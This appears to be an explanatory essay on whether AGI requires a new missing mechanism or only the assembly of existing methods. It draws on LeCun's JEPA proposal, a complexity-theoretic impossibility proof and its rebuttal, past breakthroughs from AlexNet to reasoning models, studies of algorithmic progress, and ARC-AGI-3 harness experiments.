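Predicting what comes next is harder with video than with text. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next token, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A network that must predict a single frame learns to predict the average of the possible ones, which is a blur. To avoid this, LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns the present scene into an abstract summary, another does the same for the scene that follows, and a predictor learns to predict the second summary from the first. The encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact position of the leaves on roadside trees. They could also make prediction trivial by giving every scene the same summary, so the training also rewards summaries that carry a lot of information.

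JEPAs can be stacked. In an example from Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a high level predicts that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour, milk and eggs and then mix them, and the lowest level predicts the path of the cook's hands over the next fraction of a second. A planner can likewise set subgoals at the high level and fill in the movements at lower levels.

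It isn't clear which scenario LeCun's design supports. He writes that almost all of the ideas are other people's and that he is proposing how to assemble them, which sounds like the scenario where the pieces already exist. But Meta AI acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how exactly to train the critic or how to build and train the configurator, and suggested that training world models could be the main challenge for AI over the coming decades. If those training methods don't exist, the design is still missing pieces.

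Some of the flaws have also become less serious since. Reasoning models no longer spend a fixed amount of computation on each answer, and developers achieved this without a separate actor or cost module. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy gives a more general reply in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which restates sceptical arguments in terms of the theory of computation. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough neural network can represent a world model, so he reads LeCun as claiming that the network won't learn one from training on text, even though it could hold one.

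Put that way, the claim needs evidence from trained networks. Brown told LeCun that studies of the circuits inside language models suggest the models develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun replied that the models still lack a basic grasp of physical reality. Both could be right, because text records most of what mathematicians do but little of how a cup feels as it starts to slip. Experiments with world models provide more direct evidence on this than theory can.

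### Comparison with the brain

LeCun's hard-wired cost module has a counterpart in neuroscience. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of innate circuits that produce pain, hunger, the pleasure of company and other signals that steer the learning. Byrnes thinks language models lack both these reward circuits and the cortex's learning algorithm. Nobody has fully worked out that algorithm, and he expects sudden progress once somebody does.

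Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, places more emphasis on the rewards. Pre-training uses one very simple objective. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, Marblestone proposed that the brain has many objectives, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. He and Byrnes both describe how evolution could use a few crude signals to attach rewards to things that no innate circuit could understand. For example, an innate circuit triggers alarm at small, scuttling things. Part of the learning system learns to predict that alarm, and because it draws on everything the person knows, it soon predicts alarm at the sentence "there's a spider on your back".

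The main evidence that the brain has something AI lacks is how little data it needs to learn. LeCun told Fridman that language models train on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, so a model gets tens of thousands of times as much language.

LeCun instead concludes from these figures that the model has the wrong kind of data. Its training tokens come to about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in around $10^{15}$ bytes, or 50 times as much. The child has more data by this count, so the efficiency gap depends partly on which data one includes. But much of what the eye sends is repetition, and children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well,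 so vision can't be the whole explanation. These children must have a better learning algorithm than the model, a head start, or both.

The usual reply, which Amodei gave in a cautious form, is that pre-training plays the role of evolution, so a fair comparison starts after pre-training. By then a model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples in its context window, and the gap looks much smaller. Brown draws a looser comparison, in which evolution and pre-training each follow one simple rule, to produce more offspring or to reduce prediction error, and produce complexity by applying it at scale.

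The problem with the reply is that evolution could pass on little information. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as the whole human genome. Much of what the model stores is vocabulary, facts and other learned detail that no genome contains. Humans must therefore inherit mostly ways of learning and signals about what to learn, which are the pieces Byrnes and Marblestone say are missing. Pre-training doesn't reproduce these pieces, though it may make up for their absence.

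Making up for the lack of innate rewards could be enough. An AGI does not need hunger, and many innate rewards explain what people want better than they explain what people can do. Curiosity and an infant's interest in faces and speech are more plausible candidates for a missing piece, because they determine what data a child collects. A substitute for innate rewards should work best where people have left a large written record, and worst where an AGI would have to learn something that nobody has recorded. Someone who thinks that nearly all useful work is well recorded will find the comparison with children unimportant.

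### "We just need X"

People who accept that something is missing often say it is the last missing piece. AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen collects examples in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). They take the form "we just need X", where X may be memory, self-play, continual learning, learning to learn, or AI systems that do AI research. A variant holds that all the old obstacles are gone, so AGI could come at any time.

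Benson-Tilsen objects that people can fail to see an obstacle to AGI without having a design for it. A bridge stands because somebody worked out how to make it carry the load, not merely because nothing prevents it from standing. He also thinks people confuse having some version of an idea with having the powerful version they imagined. For example, self-play gives a program endless practice at rising difficulty, and it made AlphaZero superhuman at chess and Go. Evolution also pits creatures against each other, and children play, but Benson-Tilsen argues that both have far more structure than a program playing a board game against its own copy, so having AlphaZero does not mean having whatever made self-play so productive in nature.

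The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered Benson-Tilsen a counterexample. Animal breeders get results without understanding how the animals work internally, so things that grow may succeed as long as nothing blocks them. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders choose among genomes that evolution had already refined, and that AI developers have no comparable stock of working minds to breed from. He is also unconvinced by the argument that, with so many people trying, someone will find whatever is needed. That may be true, but it is a prediction that the gap will close, and people use it as if it showed that there was no gap.

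One commenter on the post pointed out that evolution produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so researchers may not need deep insight either. Benson-Tilsen replied that evolution searches along many dimensions at once, and that shortcuts that make the search feasible might exclude the dimensions that matter. Vladimir Nesov argued that tinkering works well while there are new parts to tinker with. He said recent AI has supplied many new parts and people have not yet tried most of the simple combinations, so more surprises are likely, though nobody can say what they will be. He added that these new discoveries could also run out before AGI.

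Nick Tarleton asked why Benson-Tilsen was confident that AGI was still far off. He suggested that a clever way of training models continuously might need little new thinking, and that more computation might make up for it if the models learned less efficiently than people do. He also noted that the field had so far gained more ability from fewer ideas than people who think many ideas are missing would have predicted. In response to the suggestion that AI could speed up the research itself, Benson-Tilsen gave the example of a project in which one bottleneck takes up 50% of the time and two others take 25% each. Cutting the first to 1% nearly doubles the speed, but cutting it again to 0.1% does almost nothing. By this reasoning, a large speedup depends on whether AI helps with every part of the research, including the search for really new ideas.

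The exchange with Raemon, another commenter, shows where the two sides get stuck. Raemon thought that models already had the tools of a moderately smart person but weren't persistent enough or good enough at noticing their own mistakes. He could not see anything missing that varied training and better software around the model wouldn't supply. Benson-Tilsen said that he had answered this in the post, and he had, since the post set out to criticise that intuition.

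The bridge analogy is only partly right, because engineers design each load-bearing part of a bridge, whereas training produced language models' ability to translate and write code without anyone designing it. Training might produce more such abilities. Benson-Tilsen grants that people can build things they don't understand, but he doubts that this kind of training will lead to AGI, partly because he thinks language models cannot form new concepts as people do. His argument works against anyone who is sure that only one particular piece remains, but it does little to show that any specific piece is missing. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, with a median of about 2075, and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding it would take.

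### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a realistic amount of time.

Their proof imagines an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows, each a situation $s$ paired with a behaviour that a human might show in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. The task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

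$$p_A \ge p_{\text{guess}} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that $A$ gives a human-like response to a new situation, and $p_{\text{guess}}$ is the same probability for a random choice among all possible behaviours. The examples and the new situations come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. The program only has to be slightly more human-like than chance, and Ingenia only has to find it some of the time.

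The proof is by contradiction and uses an existing problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver gets strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory.

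Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could feed it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any program beat chance, the perfect program must exist, and if none did, it must not exist. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

"Intractable" here means that the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. If the number of steps doubled with every bit, a 300-bit situation (less than 40 characters of text) would take about $10^{90}$ steps. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

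The theorem is poor support for the missing-piece scenario, because Ingenia fails even when allowed to use undiscovered mechanisms. If the proof applied to real human behaviour, finding the missing piece wouldn't help anyone train an AGI on human data.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains why the proof by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't apply to human behaviour. They first use the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of human behaviour, but when they plug in Perfect-vs-Chance, they use it for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on the artificial strings, so the contradiction doesn't arise. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every efficiently samplable distribution, which computer scientists have known in some form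 since the 1980s.

The mistake is easy to see if one replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still follows, but the conclusion is now that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. A neural network learned to do that in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

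Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow grammar. Learning fails on distributions such as those where a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recovery, produces the answers. A defender of the theorem might say that people can carry out any algorithm, including hashing, so human behaviour contains these hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories, so they would need pen and paper, and that the learning problem may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps they wrote down.

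*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique of it in 2026. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he thinks a repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. He has since added an argument from physics. Some physical process on Earth produced creatures with language, so if producing them is intractable, either a standard assumption of complexity theory is false or humanity is an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues than it seems, because their claim is about learning from examples of behaviour, and evolution had no examples to copy.

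The proof supports a narrower but useful point, that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks do well on photographs because their bias suits photographs. Nobody has shown whether a transformer trained with today's methods has a bias that suits everything people can learn, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that researchers may never find one that does.

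## How earlier gaps were closed

Theory leaves the question open, but AI researchers have already closed some gaps that once looked fundamental. If they mostly reused published methods, that favours the assembly scenario, but if each gap took a new discovery to close, AGI may well need another.

### Image recognition

Until 2012, most computer vision researchers believed that people who understood the task had to design object recognition systems carefully by hand. They assumed that a neural network could never learn the task from labelled photographs alone. One leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton give this account in a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their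 paper on the network that changed researchers' minds.

An entry based on AlexNet, a neural network, won a 2012 contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and missed the right label on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Most of the design was decades old. Kunihiko Fukushima had published a layered network of this general kind in 1980. Several groups discovered backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and LeCun's networks were reading cheques during the 1990s. But networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that it was too difficult to do from random starting weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say this was a mistake, and that deep networks had lacked only data and computation.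 By 2012 both were available. ImageNet, which they call the "essential missing ingredient", held over 15 million labelled photographs, compared with tens of thousands in earlier collections, and two graphics chips could train a network on 1.2 million of them in five or six days.

Two newer parts, dropout and the rectified linear unit, also helped. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Without it, the network overfitted badly. The rectified linear unit is a neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. In a test on a smaller network, it reached a given training error six times faster than the older type of neuron, and the team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. If the same factor held for the full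 network, training with the older neuron would have taken about five weeks instead of six days. That delay would have been a serious nuisance in 2012, but faster chips would have removed it within a few years.

### Go and chess

Go programs once lacked a good way to judge a position. Go has far too many possible sequences of moves to search them all, and nobody could write a formula for who was winning. In 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, a result experts had thought was at least a decade away. AlphaGo kept the method that other strong Go programs used, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising sequences of moves by simulating games. DeepMind added deep networks that proposed moves and estimated the chance of winning, and trained them first on games by human experts and then on games the program played against itself.

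Its successor AlphaZero did without the human games. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, one network takes a position $s$ and returns

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move and $v$ is the expected result of the game. The search uses these estimates to decide which lines to explore, and returns a better set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result $z$. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

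$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which provides better training targets. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none, examining 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

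AlphaZero drew on much older ideas. Claude Shannon described how a computer could search for chess moves in 1950, and Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that learned from play soon afterwards. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that earlier programs had also tried self-play. The newest part was the loop in which search trains the network, and Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published a similar one in the same year as AlphaZero. DeepMind also had unusual resources, and used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games.

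AlphaZero is weaker evidence about AGI than its name suggests. It was given the exact rules, so it could simulate the outcome of any move, and every game ended with a clear score. The same method worked for three games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### The transformer and GPT-3

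Before 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, commonly LSTMs, a type that dates from 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. Information from early in a passage tends to fade, and the step-by-step reading makes it hard to spread training over many chips. In 2014, researchers working on translation added attention, which lets a network look back directly at any earlier word. The transformer, the most famous new piece in recent AI, kept attention and removed the recurrence.

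Transformers still needed separate training for each task at first. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Google's BERT set records on eleven language tasks in 2018, but developers had to adapt it to each one and it could not write a coherent paragraph. People can often pick up a new task from two or three examples, and researchers in a subfield called meta-learning were looking for special training methods that would let machines do the same. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up many language tasks from a few examples without any such method. A user put the examples in the prompt, and the model continued the pattern. GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion in total.

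Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the contributions of architecture and scale are hard to separate. They trained small LSTMs and small transformers with increasing amounts of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The value of the transformer therefore depended on how much computation developers would later use, and anyone who had compared the two only at a small scale would have underestimated it.

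### Reasoning models

By 2023, language models could explain almost anything fluently but often failed at problems with many dependent steps. LeCun had listed the fixed amount of computation per answer among their flaws and proposed a new architecture. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released four months later, kept the existing architecture but were trained with reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning. In this training, a model might write out a solution to a mathematics problem and receive a reward if a program finds that the final answer is correct. Nobody has to mark the individual steps, and the model picks up habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach because they lead to more correct answers.

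The components of reasoning models were also already known. Reinforcement learning was decades old. In 2022, researchers showed that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, and another group trained a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Developers still had to find a training method that stayed stable over long runs, and they needed a pre-trained model good enough to sometimes succeed on its own. Gundlach and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though reasoning models cost substantially more to run.

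In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge describes this switch to rewards that a program can check as the main algorithmic improvement of the preceding three years or so, but he adds that it depends vitally on the datasets. Closing the gap took both the method and the data, since a million problems with checkable answers are much less useful to a developer who has no good way to train a model on them.

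| Gap | New pieces | New combination | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs (2012) | Dropout and a recent type of artificial neuron | Convolutional networks trained on graphics chips | 1.2 million training images |
| Playing Go and chess by general methods (2015–2017) | A loop in which search trains the network | Tree search, deep networks and self-play | 5,000 chips to generate practice games |
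| Learning a language task from a few examples (2017–2020) | The transformer | Attention without recurrence, trained to predict text | Over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 |
| Reasoning in many steps (2024 onwards) | A stable recipe for reinforcement learning on long written reasoning | Written-out steps and automatic checking of answers | Large sets of checkable problems and longer answers |

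Every advance in the table involved at least one new piece, which weakens the case for citing this history in favour of the assembly scenario. But most of the new pieces were modest, and a specialist working a year or two before each advance would have recognised nearly everything in it. Only the transformer looks like a major invention. Nothing in the table resembles the full theory of mind that some sceptics expect AGI to require.

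### Minds assembled from modules

Some researchers tried to assemble a mind more directly, by building a separate component for each mental faculty and connecting them. The best-known result is Soar, a cognitive architecture (a fixed framework meant to support all of a mind's activity) that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s. Soar keeps a description of its current situation in a working memory and its knowledge in if–then rules. Rules that match the situation propose actions, and other rules express preferences among them. If the preferences don't settle on an action, Soar reaches an impasse and treats the choice as a new problem to solve. It then stores the solution as a new rule, so that it won't reach the same impasse again. In the 1990s, Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in military exercises.

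OpenCog, an open-source project that Ben Goertzel launched in 2008, was more openly a plan for AGI. It stored all knowledge in one large network of linked concepts. Several algorithms worked together on this network, including a form of logic that handles uncertainty and an evolutionary search for small programs. When one algorithm got stuck, another was supposed to help it. Goertzel stated the assembly scenario very clearly in 2018, when he claimed that AGI needed no radically different algorithms.

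A year later, two American computing organisations published a plan for the whole field, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). Its milestone for 2024 was that developers would create AI systems by working out which capabilities they needed and "selecting and configuring appropriate off-the-shelf components". By 2034, these systems would handle unexpected situations through first principles, analogy and causal reasoning. But Gil and Selman write in the same chapter that researchers did not understand how best to design the overall control of an integrated system, and they call for a new "Science of Integration". The plan therefore allowed five years for researchers to learn how to assemble such systems and for assembly to become routine.

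Neither Soar nor OpenCog came close to the breadth of later language models. One reason is that people had to supply much of the knowledge by hand. Another is that the modules had no common way to represent information. A logic module needs symbols such as "cup" and "on the table", while a vision module produces arrays of numbers, so a programmer has to define the translation between each such pair of modules. I suspect most observers would say the most serious problem is learning across modules.

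 When the whole system fails, nothing calculates how each part should change, whereas backpropagation does exactly that for every weight in a neural network.

In *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, Kurshan (2023) argues that system design is itself the missing piece, and that existing modules might need complete redesigns before they could work together in an AGI. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue instead that four decades of research on cognitive architectures have already characterised the mechanisms, and that the companies now pursuing AGI are not consulting that work. They translate the research into modern terms but offer no working system, and building a memory that does what they describe would take much more work.

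Some of this tradition has returned in the harness. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite CoALA, a framework that organises language-model agents around separate memories, a set of permitted actions and a repeated decision cycle, much as Soar did. The parts are easier to join now because the language model reads and writes ordinary text, so a programmer can connect a database or a calculator without inventing a formal language for it. The roadmap's 2024 milestone was half met. Developers build systems from off-the-shelf components, but one general model supplies most of the capabilities that the roadmap expected from separate components.

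The failure of the older projects is therefore weak evidence about whether today's parts are enough. It is weak evidence even about the older designs, since nobody ever ran OpenCog with anything like GPT-3's budget. Goertzel could still be right that the necessary algorithms already existed, even if he was wrong about which ones mattered. Backpropagation, reinforcement learning and the transformer had all been published when he made the claim, and it would hold if methods built on them reached AGI without a radical new algorithm.

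### Measuring what each innovation contributed

Researchers have also tried to measure how much new pieces and scale each contributed, usually by asking how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gain came from.

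They removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time, including its type of neuron, its optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and its way of encoding word order. Most were worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold:

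- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from the corrected balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022
- 2.6-fold from everything else in the reconstruction

On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. By this account, progress came from a couple of large steps, whose benefits grew with budgets, and many small refinements in between.

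The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, points out that the result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude of computation. Ho still finds the general idea plausible. His best guess is that software improvements of all kinds cut the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, which would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. The algorithms in those two models don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks better data and a few innovations that improve with scale both contributed, though he isn't sure they account for the whole gain.

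Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data by training small models on combinations of published training recipes and published bodies of text, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 existing models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to computation. The computation behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold, while techniques shared across the field contributed only a factor of 7.5.

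These results seem to disagree about whether architecture, data or computation matters most, largely because the studies have different starting points. Gundlach and colleagues start with the LSTM, so the transformer dominates their results. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and Mertens and colleagues start later still, which leaves fewer major inventions to find. Mertens and colleagues also end their frontier comparison with GPT-4.5, which was not trained as a reasoning model, so their result provides very little evidence about the most recent of the four cases.

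Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example of how measured progress depends on the baseline. Some modern transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each token. A series of such models with growing budgets appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary transformer. The rules of the measurement also affect the result. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examines "speedruns", contests to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible, and finds that changes to the architecture contributed most. Entrants all use the same training text, so the contests can't measure gains from better data.

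Efficiency is also an incomplete measure of what a new piece contributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as save computation. Patel and Han interpret their own result similarly. They think the model improvements probably mattered mainly because they made larger amounts of computation usable, since big training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. If so, much of what the table above lists under scale also depended on small inventions that aren't remembered as breakthroughs.

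### Hindsight and the counting of pieces

Once an idea has succeeded, its precursors are easy to find. In 2011, convolutional networks were in the literature along with thousands of other ideas, but researchers didn't know that they were the ones to scale up, and many experts who knew about them considered them a dead end. The mechanism that AGI needs could likewise be in a neglected paper today. The assembly scenario would then be technically correct, but developers would be hardly better off than if nobody had thought of the mechanism. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case researchers would have to spend heavily to discover which idea was the good one.

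The four cases are also a biased sample, because they are all gaps that closed. Catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989, still has no accepted solution for frontier models, despite decades of proposed remedies and far larger networks. A list of gaps that stayed open would make known methods look much less sufficient. People also forget the pieces that experts once thought essential but nobody turned out to need, such as hand-written grammars for machine translation, and this biases the sample in the opposite direction.

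Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, divides the period differently. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. The boundaries are loose, since reasoning models appeared during his age of scaling. But his division suggests that a few years of rapid progress from scaling are poor evidence that AI research no longer needs new ideas.

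The answer also depends on how finely one counts. Someone who counts only the broadest ideas, such as training a large neural network by backpropagation on a lot of data, will find nothing new since the 1980s. Someone who counts architectures and training methods will find perhaps two or three new pieces in the four cases. Someone who counts each type of neuron, optimiser and stabilising trick will find dozens, and that count makes the missing-piece scenario almost certain, since researchers will surely find some further trick before they reach AGI.

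It is more useful to compare pieces by estimating how far behind developers would have been without them. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM trained with a 2023 computing budget would have done only as well as an early transformer trained with 1/352 of that budget. Budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so developers without the transformer would have been roughly four years behind, and the gap would have widened each year. The true delay would probably have been longer, because LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips and equal loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities. A similar estimate suggests that the rectified linear unit saved a year or two. If AGI lacks only a piece of this size, growing budgets might make up for it, at least for a while. In the strongest form of the missing-piece scenario, AGI requires a mechanism that no affordable amount of computation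 could replace, and none of the four cases is a clear example of one.

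## Experiments that change the setup and keep the model

In the historical cases, developers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what the older systems lacked. A more controlled test is to keep a trained model's weights fixed and change only the harness, the software around the model. If the model can then do something it couldn't do before, its training had already produced everything the ability required of the model, and only the harness was lacking.

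When no harness helps, the model may lack something, or nobody may have built the right harness yet. When a harness does help, the improvement may come from what the harness adds. If someone connects a language model to a chess engine, the pair will beat any grandmaster, but the language model plays no better than before. This would still count as assembling AGI from existing pieces, since the engine is a known piece. But a person had to choose the engine for that one task, and an AGI ought to need much less help of that kind. Experiments are more informative when they change something general, such as how much of its own past the model can see.

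### Games without instructions

Many of these experiments use the ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet introduced in his 2019 paper. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out that puzzle's own rule and apply it to a new grid. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%.

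ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games with several levels each. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player sees a 64×64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, such as moving or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. In a game called FT09, small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, and the player has to work this out by trial and error.

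Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 back in two sets of 55, one semi-private and one fully private. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize does not regard scores on the public games as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. Scores on different sets are also not comparable.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it on first exposure to the game. A system gets full credit for the level if it uses no more actions than the median, and less credit the more actions it uses beyond that. Later levels count for more. Computation between actions doesn't affect the score, so a system can compute for as long as its budget allows before each action.

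A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is better than a typical person would get. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people, but the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it. The online commenter momom2 objects that a game can qualify when only two people in ten solve it, and that the scoring then defines human performance as 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. The objection is fair when judging whether an AI is at human level, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two harnesses for the same model.

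In the spring of 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on the semi-private games, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to turn this into a general rule. In one game, Opus discovered by its sixth move that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it could copy the target pattern by rotating the container and then pouring. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they cleared a level by luck with a wrong theory of the game, then kept the theory when the next level contradicted it.

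ARC Prize had run both models in a harness that discarded most of their thinking, so the setup may have caused some of the failures in that analysis. Readers could reasonably have concluded from the failures that language models lacked a mechanism for building world models, and some of the failures may well have been due to the models themselves.

### Two settings

OpenAI looked into this after its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

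Sol reasons privately before each action, and the harness deleted that reasoning right after the action. On the next turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 grids, and in a long game the model lost its early observations.

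OpenAI then switched on two features it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. One keeps the private reasoning in the history, and the other, compaction, replaces cutting off the oldest messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

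Neither setting is a new mechanism, and the weights stayed the same, so about 25 points of the apparent gap came from the test setup. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

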